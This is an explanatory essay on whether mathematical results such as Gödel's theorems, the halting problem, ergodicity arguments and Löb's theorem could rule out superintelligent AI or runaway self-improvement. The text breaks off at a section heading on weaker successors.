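# Could a theorem rule out superintelligent AI, and what would it have to show?

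## What a barrier to superintelligence would block

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. One much-discussed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable version of itself, which then does the same. If each step also makes the next one faster or larger, the process becomes runaway self-improvement. Some people expect this to happen, while others suspect that mathematics or logic forbids it, much as thermodynamics forbids an engine that runs without fuel. A barrier theorem would be a mathematical proof that superintelligence, a route to it, or a runaway pace is impossible.

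The candidate barriers come from mathematical logic, the theory of computation, information theory and physics, and they differ a good deal in what they would rule out if they held. All of them bear on an argument from 1965.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Later writers cite this version of the argument, but Good, a mathematician who had worked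 with Alan Turing, described an early version in 1959, and Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century (*All quotes from Irving John Good's*, organism.earth). The argument does not depend on that forecast, which turned out to be wrong.

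In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers expanded Good's few sentences into an argument with three premises, so that opponents would have to say which step they reject. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that soon afterwards, people or machines will extend the method that produced it and obtain a system more intelligent than any human. The third is that this system will lead to superintelligence. Chalmers qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", which sets aside disasters, lack of will and deliberate prevention.

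Good's reasoning supports the third premise, and Chalmers turned it into an induction. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than every human, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between them. Suppose that every system AIₙ can build a system AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ. Then the chain never stops, and enough steps of size δ lead to superintelligence. On some scales, however, endless steps need not add up to much, so Chalmers treats δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough.

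All of this depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considered this the most promising part of the argument to attack. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation is still more intelligent than the last, but even infinitely many generations would raise intelligence by only about 21% in total.

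A barrier could also deny other premises. Perhaps no machine can match a human mind, or human intelligence is already near a ceiling. Perhaps people cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves. Skill at designing AI might grow without other abilities improving, or a capable system might see reasons not to build a successor (the new or modified system that a self-improving system creates). Chalmers thought it unlikely that evolution had happened to stop near an upper limit. He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and motives the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen.

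AI systems already outperform human experts at work where a program can check the answer, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July survey of 1,250 papers. An early example, FunSearch, found new constructions for the cap set problem, the problem of how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve, a later and more general system, found faster routines for matrix multiplication, and Google used its discoveries in the company's own AI infrastructure. AI also does a growing share of AI research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May. It also reports estimates by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI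 coding help accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Chen and colleagues describe a system that ran all the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention and placed 8th of roughly 4,000 entrants on a public leaderboard. People had set the system's objective, and Chen and colleagues think choosing research problems is the part that still keeps humans involved.

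### Existence, route and pace

A barrier to existence would show that no superintelligence is possible, whoever builds it and however they do it. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, offered a theorem of this kind. Ismail counts a machine as superhuman only if no human outperforms it in any game, so the proof needs only one game in which a human does. The game is a long "centipede game", in which two players take turns either to stop or to continue. A machine that stops at once does badly, since people in experiments earn significantly more by continuing until the later stages. From three assumptions, named Freedom of the Mind, Access and Rationality, Ismail derives that a human outperforms the machine in repeated play, and therefore that no superhuman machine exists.

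That proof depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. A system could lose the centipede game and still exceed the best scientists, programmers and strategists at nearly everything else they do. Ismail's theorem, if its assumptions hold, rules out a machine that no human can beat at anything, but a system could be superintelligent without meeting that standard.

A barrier to a route would close one way of building superintelligence. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) argues that language models that train on their own output degenerate if they receive no lasting external signal, meaning information or correction from outside a system's own output, such as data, experiments or a proof checker. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't rule out superintelligence, because Zenil explicitly excludes systems with a continuing external signal. The paper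 also recommends another route, which combines neural networks with a search for programs that explain the data.

The pace of growth is a separate matter again. Chalmers quotes a calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject: if computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what this picture needs. Growth towards infinity at a fixed date is possible only if the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. If building and testing a successor always takes at least a month, no such date exists. Growth could even then be faster than exponential, and nothing in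 the result prevents superintelligence from arriving at the end of a longer wait. (A later section takes up growth models and physical limits.)

The three targets are not equally hard to rule out. A proof that superintelligence cannot exist would also settle the questions of route and pace, whereas a proof against one route would leave other routes open. Good's chain of self-designing machines is only one route. Human engineers might reach superintelligence without handing over the design work, and Chalmers also discusses enhanced human brains. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that none of the sceptical theorems in their survey limits what self-improvement within fixed bounds could achieve under human direction.

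### The ban on perpetual motion

People who hope for a barrier theorem often compare superintelligence to perpetual motion. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, Lawrence (2025) imagines the car makers of 1925 competing to build a car that needs no fuel, and compares them with the companies now investing in superintelligence. The second law of thermodynamics rules out such a car. Under that law, the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never decreases. Lawrence would like an equivalent law for intelligence.

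The search begins with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to lower entropy without doing work. Landauer's principle, that erasing information must release heat, is one way to reconcile the demon with the second law. It connects information to thermodynamics, and Lawrence has built a mathematical "game", sealed off from observers, in which a similar connection follows from a few axioms. Lawrence describes the work as still far from its goal. A footnote adds that, strictly, the counterpart of perpetual motion is a "superintelligence singularity". The barrier would therefore block runaway self-improvement, but it would not rule out a superintelligence that arrives slowly.

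The second law is so effective because it applies to a machine whatever its design. An inspector who knows that a machine takes in no energy can reject it without looking at the gears. Nobody has found a similar quantity for intelligence, one that we could measure in any system and that no redesign could raise. Evolution is also some evidence against a simple law that forbids intelligence to grow. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, an online essay that asks the same question as Lawrence, points out that evolution produced humans from apes without any intelligence to guide it. And the second law permits cars that burn petrol, because they take in energy as fuel. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it buys chips and electricity, collects data and runs experiments.

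### Logic bombs

Another hope is that a reasoner trying to improve itself would hit a "logic bomb", a logical trap that halts or wrecks it. (In computer security, the term means malicious code that waits for a trigger.) In a cruder science fiction version, the hero disables a computer by feeding it a paradox. TV Tropes, a website that catalogues plot devices, calls this a "Logic Bomb" and lists the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", as the standard choice. The review *Monkey Wrench* (2019) gives Isaac Asimov's 1941 story "Liar!" as the earliest case its author knows of.

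The fictional computer breaks down because it cannot leave a question unanswered, but a real program can give up after a minute and do something else. A serious logic bomb would therefore have to be one that every self-improving system must encounter. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, looks for one in self-modification. Perrier argues that to modify something, a system needs a fixed point of reference outside the operation. If the system begins to modify the reference point too, the structure by which it refers to itself collapses, and the liar paradox appears in the algebra. This would matter most for systems that rewrite their own standard of improvement. Chen and colleagues distinguish such open-ended self-improvement from the bounded kind, in which the system improves against a fixed external test, and nearly all of the work they surveyed is bounded. On that reading,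 Perrier's argument would block only open-ended self-improvement.

Most proposed logic bombs use older materials, namely Gödel's theorems and the halting problem.

### Gödel's two theorems

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer can carry out. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, where a program can check whether each step of a derivation obeys the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is a minimum requirement because an inconsistent system proves every statement, true or false.

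Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that, for any consistent formal system F that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, there are statements in F's language that F can neither prove nor disprove. The proof gives a mechanical procedure for writing down such a statement from a description of F. The second theorem shows that no such system can prove its own consistency.

Both theorems are about provability in one particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against the common belief that Gödel found truths that nobody can ever prove. If F cannot prove a statement, another system can, even if it is only F with that statement added as an axiom. The enlarged system has unprovable statements of its own, and so on without end. The theorems do not apply to some useful theories, such as the arithmetic of addition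 without multiplication and the standard first-order theory of the real numbers. Both are complete, meaning that they settle every statement in their language.

Gödel's second theorem could stop an AI system from improving itself if the system required proof that its successor's reasoning was consistent. Suppose the system reasons within F, and its successor reasons within F or some extension of F. The required proof does not exist in F, so the system could not hand over to the successor. A later section examines Löb's theorem, a closely related result that sharpens this difficulty. But a self-improving system could instead test whether its successor is better, as developers do with new models today.

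### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to write one program that can always determine which. Turing's 1936 work led to a short proof that no such program exists.

Suppose a program H takes any program p and any input x and always correctly outputs whether p halts on x. We can use H to write another program, D, which takes a program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When we run D on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's output. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with programs down the side and inputs along the top, D reverses every entry on the diagonal, where a program is run on its own text.

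This is a worst-case result. It shows that every method fails on some instance of the problem, but it doesn't establish how hard the typical instance is. Programmers prove every day that particular programs halt, and the T2 Temporal Prover did so automatically for certain parts of Windows device drivers. A checker that may answer "don't know" avoids the contradiction, and one can build a series of better and better checkers that never give a wrong answer. The essay *What are the limits of superintelligence?* applies this to self-improvement. A self-improving system has to analyse only the programs it is considering, and it can drop one it cannot analyse and try another. It will miss some improvements this way, and a later section considers how much that matters.

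In Good's argument, an ultraintelligent machine has to outdo people, not solve every problem, and no one has shown that people have a general method for the halting problem. Popular accounts often miss this distinction. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна (RBC-Ukraine) told its readers that the halting problem refutes the idea of a technological singularity, on the grounds that no machine can solve every problem.

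### The form of an impossibility theorem

Most of these results share one form: for every system in class C, under assumptions A, P cannot happen.

| Result | Class C | Assumptions A | What cannot happen (P) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's second theorem | Formal systems with enough arithmetic | The system is consistent | The system proves its own consistency | None directly |
| Halting problem | All programs | None beyond the definition of a program | One program decides every case correctly | None directly |
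| Ismail | Machines that play games against people | Freedom of the Mind, Access, Rationality | No human outperforms the machine in any game | Existence |
| Zenil | Models that train on their own output | No lasting external signal | Self-improvement without limit | Route |
| Ord | Feedback loops from AI into AI research | Generation time does not rapidly approach zero | Infinite growth by a fixed date | Pace |

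A theorem is easier to question when it is set out this way. An engineer may be able to build something outside C, or an assumption in A may be false of real systems. Even if the proof is correct, a superintelligence may not need P, as in the first two rows.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) recalls computer scientists who declared that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go, both of which machines later did. The paper defends a much narrower claim, that no machine will ever compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is the idealised computer that Turing used to define computation. This limit would apply to machines of any intelligence. It would keep them below the human level only if human minds can compute such functions, and a few philosophers and mathematicians have argued that minds do surpass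 machines in something like this way.

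## Arguments that no machine can match a human mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds can do something no computer can. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of complex systems. Both arguments are meant to show that a machine cannot even equal a person.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

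For a formal system F, Gödel constructed a sentence, usually written G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it would also prove that a proof of G(F) exists, because F can check proofs. That would contradict G(F), making F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true because that is what it states.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument about minds:

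1. Every machine is a concrete version of some formal system. It has only a limited number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so we can write them down as rules and axioms. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, its system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
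4. The mind can therefore do something that the machine cannot. This holds for every machine, so the mind is not a machine.

Adding the missing sentence as an axiom only gives the machine a new Gödel sentence. Lucas pointed out that the same happens if a programmer makes the machine keep adding its own Gödel sentences forever. A finite rule generates all of these sentences, so Gödel's procedure still applies to the system that includes the rule.

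Even if this argument is right, it may not rule out superintelligence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that the argument would refute "strong artificial intelligence", the view that a machine could have the same cognitive abilities as a human. But Lucas allowed that a machine might do much better than a human mind in nearly all respects, and he called the question that defeats the machine rather trivial. He wanted to show that minds and machines differ, and one small difference is enough for that. A single failure is compatible with superintelligence here, as it is in Ismail's centipede game.

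Alan Turing had suggested that machines might behave quite differently above some critical level of complexity, as a nuclear pile does above a critical size. Lucas also conceded that a very complex artefact might begin to have a mind of its own, and might even get the Gödel question right. He said it would then no longer be a "machine", because nobody could work out its behaviour from its parts. But whether we call it a machine doesn't affect whether superintelligence can exist.

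### Whether we know that we are consistent

The third premise is the most doubtful. Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F itself can prove this conditional, as the logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995). A person can outdo the machine only if the person also knows that F is consistent. And if F is meant to capture everything the person can prove, the person must know that their own reasoning is consistent.

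In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered this kind of argument before Lucas published it. He observed that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who outwits one machine has not beaten all machines, since another may be cleverer. Lucas replied to this last point that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must name a single machine that equals it, and that each one they name will fail. This reply does not address Turing's first point.

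Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, in which it works as designed and still gets something wrong. A machine that generalises from past cases will sometimes make errors of conclusion. In a 1947 lecture, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, Turing said that a machine cannot be intelligent if people expect it to be infallible.

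The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Such a machine would prove even its own Gödel sentence, so the argument does not apply to it. Lucas answered that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, while people withdraw a contradiction once they notice it. He compared our inconsistencies to a machine's occasional malfunctions and added that we can resolve to get rid of any that appear. But someone can make that resolution without knowing whether any contradictions remain. Lucas mentioned an awkward example, naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned out to be inconsistent.

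Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, argued that individual mathematicians make errors but can correct them, and that what matters is what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He claimed that doubting the reliability of this ideal reasoning would undermine all of science. Feferman's work suggests that science needs much less. A formal system reducible to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, appears to be enough for all the mathematics that scientists use. A physicist can trust that mathematics without knowing that every method of proof available to humans is consistent.

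The ability to correct errors does not separate people from programs either. Lucas maintained that Gödel's results still apply to a fallible machine that corrects itself, but a simple program shows that they need not apply to such a machine's final answers. When asked whether another program halts, it answers "runs forever", runs that program, and changes its answer to "halts" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once per question, and its final answer is always right. This does not solve the halting problem, because in general nobody can tell whether an answer is final. Yet no consistent formal system has exactly those final answers as its theorems, so Lucas's first premise fails for programs of this kind. An ideal mathematician who eventually corrects every error might be such a program.

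### A machine that does not know which machine it is

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, an essay first published in 1967, rebuilt Lucas's argument to find out what Gödel's theorems really imply. Let S be everything that some person can prove, together with whatever follows from it logically. Benacerraf granted Lucas that the person proves only truths. S is then consistent, and since the person can follow this reasoning, the person can prove that S is consistent. Now suppose there is a machine W that meets three conditions:

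- The person can prove that W is capable of arithmetic.
- The person can prove that S contains everything W proves.
- W proves everything in S.

The second condition lets the person prove that W is consistent, because W's theorems are part of a consistent set. The first condition lets the person put this in the arithmetical form that Gödel's second theorem concerns. The third condition implies that W can prove it too. But by Gödel's theorem, a consistent W cannot prove its own consistency, so no machine meets all three conditions.

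Lucas would give up the third condition and conclude that the person can prove things W cannot. Benacerraf pointed out that we could just as well give up the second. Perhaps the person is a machine whose program is too complex for the person to discover. Nobody can write down a machine's Gödel sentence without knowing its program, and watching the machine's output may never reveal that program. Gödel's theorems therefore allow us to be machines, as long as we cannot find out which machines we are.

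In his rejoinder *Satan stultified*, Lucas (1968) described the argument as a recipe for refuting any particular version of mechanism, not a direct proof that the mind is more than a machine. The mechanist must first make a specific claim. The recipe may work against a philosopher who claims to know that a particular program matches the human mind, but AI developers don't need to make such a claim. They can build a system and test it, and it can outperform people even if nobody ever proves anything about how it compares with a mind.

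In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. The theorems do not settle which is true. Even Feferman, who considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, found that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

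### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose defended a Gödelian argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first concludes, more cautiously than Lucas, that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they can know to be reliable. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepted this conclusion but saw no threat to AI in it. If the brain runs an algorithm, that algorithm may be as complex as the brain itself and look nothing like a neat list of axioms and rules, so we should not expect to be able to verify it by inspection.

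Penrose agreed that such an algorithm is logically possible but found it far-fetched. He argued that our remote ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics, so natural selection would not have favored an algorithm for it. He also argued that if AI researchers produced the algorithm through a training process, they would know that process and could construct the corresponding formal system from it.

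But natural selection could have favoured a general ability to learn and reason, which people later applied to mathematics. Penrose's account is similar, except that he calls this ability "understanding" and argues that no computer can have it. Knowing the training process may let researchers write down the final program, but they would still have to show that it proves only truths. Developers of today's language models have the training code and every number inside the finished model, but cannot tell by inspection which answers will be right.

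Penrose's second argument tries to avoid inspecting the algorithm. Suppose that a system F captures every method of proof available to humans, and abbreviate this assumption as "I am F". Then F proves only truths, and so does F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F". F′ therefore has a true Gödel sentence, G(F′), that it cannot prove. But I have just inferred G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, and F′ should be able to make the same inference. So I am not F, and the same reasoning works for any other system.

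Chalmers found this argument much more interesting than the first, and thought the problem lay in the assumption that we know we are consistent. Using a proof suggested by Daryl McCullough, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. Let G be the sentence "I do not believe G". If I believed G, I would also believe that I believed it, and my beliefs would contradict each other. I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, so I conclude that I do not believe G. But that conclusion is G, so now I do believe it. The formal version assumes that a reasoner, whether or not it is a computer, can do arithmetic, knows what it believes, knows that it can draw simple inferences, and is certain of its own consistency. Benacerraf had found a similar paradox in the principle that whatever I can prove is true, and admitted that it cast doubt even on the modest result he had kept from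 Lucas's argument.

In reply, Penrose restricted our trust in ourselves to statements that a particular program never halts. The paradoxical sentence is not of that kind, so the contradiction does not arise. Penrose imagined a believer that asserts such a statement if and only if it is true, and pointed out that this believer can consistently trust itself. The example shows that limited self-trust can be harmless, but the believer is infallible by definition and, as Penrose noted, is not a computer. It remains disputed whether human mathematicians are anything like it. McCullough concluded, in a passage Sarma (2006) quotes in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, that the limit lies in our ability to reason about our own reasoning and puts computers at no disadvantage to humans.

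Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* contains a dialogue with a robot mathematician, but in 1996 Penrose did not believe that any robot controlled by computation could talk so fluently and intelligently. Language models on ordinary computers now talk this way. Penrose could still be right that they lack conscious understanding, but that alone would not rule out superintelligence, which is a matter of performance.

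Penrose attributes the human advantage to the brain's use of undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that on this view thinking may still be computation, but of a kind that a Turing machine cannot do. If so, the barrier would apply to present-day computers but would not stop engineers from building a device that uses the same physics as the brain.

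### Complex systems and ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument of their 2022 book that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system evolves, constantly exchanges energy with its environment, and has no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can model it only partially and approximately, so they conclude that no program can reproduce its behaviour, however fast the computer.

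The formal part of the case depends on ergodicity. Take a set of possible states with a probability for each region of states, and a rule T that moves the system from one state to the next without changing those probabilities. The system is ergodic if every region that T maps exactly onto itself has probability 0 or 1. In other words, the system does not divide into separate parts in which it could stay forever. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved what follows for any measurable quantity f with a finite average. If we track f through one long history of an ergodic system, its average approaches the average over all possible states:

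(1/n) [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f]

A process is non-ergodic for a quantity if the quantity's long-run average does not exist or can differ from its average over all possibilities.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, a player who started with £100 and had 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence, while the expected value is about £13,150 because a few players get extremely lucky.

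Machine learning relies on averages too. A learner adjusts itself to make few errors on its training examples, and its error rate on them is a good guide to new cases if those come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations outside that distribution, so even excellent results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future.

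This argument conflates being non-ergodic with being impossible to learn. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the average over both coins is 50% heads, while the share of heads in any single run settles near 90% or 10%. Yet after a few dozen tosses, anyone can tell which coin it is and predict the rest as well as chance allows. The gamble is just as easy to learn, since its two factors never change. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, because those lack recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends on that further claim, which non-ergodicity does not establish. Even if the claim is right and a learner has no guarantee of success, it may still succeed.

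### Approximating and simulating a brain

The universal approximation theorems seem to support the view that a machine could match a human mind. They show that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed region as closely as we like, if the layer is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network should be able to produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems do not show that training will find the right network. The theorems also concern a fixed function on a fixed domain, whereas complex systems have shifting domains and perhaps no stable function at all. These are good reasons not to treat universal approximation as proof that human-level AI is possible, but they do not prove that it is impossible.

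The other argument is based on physics. According to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that is finite in the relevant sense. Deutsch meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. The brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it and do whatever it does.

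Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved.
- A simulation needs the equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as their surroundings, and nobody could measure all that.
- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain, and would not predict an open environment.

The second objection is a strong one against copying a brain particle by particle. Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody could obtain the model, and say explicitly that they do not consider a complex system's dynamics uncomputable once someone knows them. Taken alone, this objection rules out one method but leaves open whether some other program could be as intelligent as a person. The third objection would also count against people, because a human brain follows a single history and cannot predict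 an open environment either. A simulation that responded as the person would have would be as intelligent as the person.

### Whether intelligence needs a model of the brain

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine can be intelligent because nobody can model the brain. Their argument depends on the premise that an intelligent machine must contain such a model. They defend this premise by pointing to neurological and psychiatric illness and to drugs, which show that even a partial disturbance of the brain can harm its abilities. This shows that a brain needs most of its parts, but not that a system with a different design would need the same ones. The programs that beat champions at chess and Go do not simulate the champions' brains, and AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices without a model of a mathematician.

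People also have to learn from a non-ergodic past. Each of us has one life, in a world that keeps changing, and evolution shaped our brains in environments that no longer exist. If learning from such a past made adequate behaviour in new situations impossible, people couldn't manage it either. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. But they also hold that the mind is entirely physical. Some physical systems therefore have this ability, and Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why no artificial one could. Guerzhoy makes a similar objection to arguments from computational difficulty, pointing out that a physical process on Earth has already produced organisms with human-level language.

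Landgrebe and Smith name one ability that they think training can never produce: the practical know-how that people use unconsciously. They say no suitable training data for it could ever exist. That may be true of written data, but a robot can collect its own data by trying things and recording what happens. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that such experience could never be enough.

### Benchmarks and new proofs

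The remaining evidence against Landgrebe and Smith is what AI systems can already do. They reply that the usual benchmarks are unreliable, mainly because of contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Several leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code to limit contamination, leading models scored about 23% at its release. Landgrebe and Smith caution that its tasks are also longer and harder.

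OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse than it is, so the audit's findings do not all support Landgrebe and Smith. They also acknowledge that bad benchmarks do not show that the ability is missing, and that models still make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination.

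They also predict that properly designed tests, with new material that nobody can optimise for, will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training data. Mathematical research is close to being such a test. AI systems have now proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so their training data could not have contained complete proofs. Proof checkers have verified these proofs line by line, and unlike a human rater's judgement, a proof checker's result does not depend on how confident the writing sounds. The systems did learn older mathematics from their training data, but human mathematicians also learn from earlier work.

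Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is not a complex system in their sense, because its rules are explicit and do not change. An AI's success in mathematics would then be little evidence that it could handle diplomacy or run a company in a crisis. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the barrier much narrower than the one they claimed, because it would exclude mathematics and much of programming, on which AI research depends.

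## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose a machine can do mathematics and programming well enough to redesign itself, but adopts a new design only after proving that it is safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the machine from approving a successor that reasons as well as it does. This is a problem in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers. In the simplest version, the machine cannot even approve an exact copy of itself.

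### An agent that acts only on what it can prove

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) starts with an agent that has a goal G and reasons in a formal system T. The agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action leads to G. This makes it very cautious, but if T proves only truths, every action it takes leads to G.

Suppose that one possible action is to switch on a successor that follows the same rule. The agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will lead to G. If the agent could work out all the successor's actions in advance, it would hardly need the successor, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want it to be able to approve a successor whose actions it cannot predict. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the science fiction novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought that writers could not write convincingly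 about characters far more intelligent than themselves. Similarly, people can be sure that a chess program will beat them without knowing which moves it will play.

The agent would have to reason in general terms, roughly: "My successor will act only if T proves that the action leads to G. Whatever T proves is true. So the action will lead to G." The second sentence is the problem. The agent reasons in T, so T would have to prove that whatever it proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that an agent's design "tiles" if the agent can approve successors that share its design.

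James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses a simpler example. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a certain other program as its successor. We want it and every later program in the chain to take the chocolate. An obvious design always takes the chocolate, and accepts a successor only if it can prove that every chain starting with that successor keeps taking it. Anyone who trusts the program's proofs can see that this design is safe. But the program cannot prove this about itself, so it rejects a copy of itself.

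### Löb's theorem and its proof

Write □P for "T proves P". If T can do enough arithmetic, it has three properties:

- If T proves P, then T also proves □P, because T can check the proof.
- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- T proves □P → □□P, which is the first property stated inside T.

Löb's theorem is that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof adapts an old paradox. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose that it is true. Then Santa Claus exists, because that is what follows from it. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb replaced "true" with "provable in T", which turns the paradox into a valid proof. Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences supplies a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P, or "if T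 proves this sentence, then P". Assume that T proves □P → P. Then:

1. T proves L → (□L → P), by the definition of L.
2. By the first two properties, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. T also proves □L → □□L, by the third property, so it proves □L → □P.
4. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By the first property, T proves □L.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves P.

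Now suppose that T has complete self-trust, meaning that it proves □P → P (if T proves P, then P is true) for every sentence P. Then T proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. T is therefore inconsistent.

The case of 0 = 1 is Gödel's second theorem in another form, since a system that can prove it has no proof of 0 = 1 has proved its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends the restriction to every other sentence. T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can prove P. The agent can therefore trust its successor's proof that an action leads to G only if it could prove the same thing itself. The agent can still act on a proof once it has found one, but it can't approve in advance all the proofs that a successor might find.

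In the chocolate example, let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. To approve its own copy, the first program would need to prove "if T proves that Y is safe, then Y is safe". T can prove that Y is not safe, so this amounts to proving that T never proves that Y is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can do that only if it is inconsistent.

### Ever weaker successors

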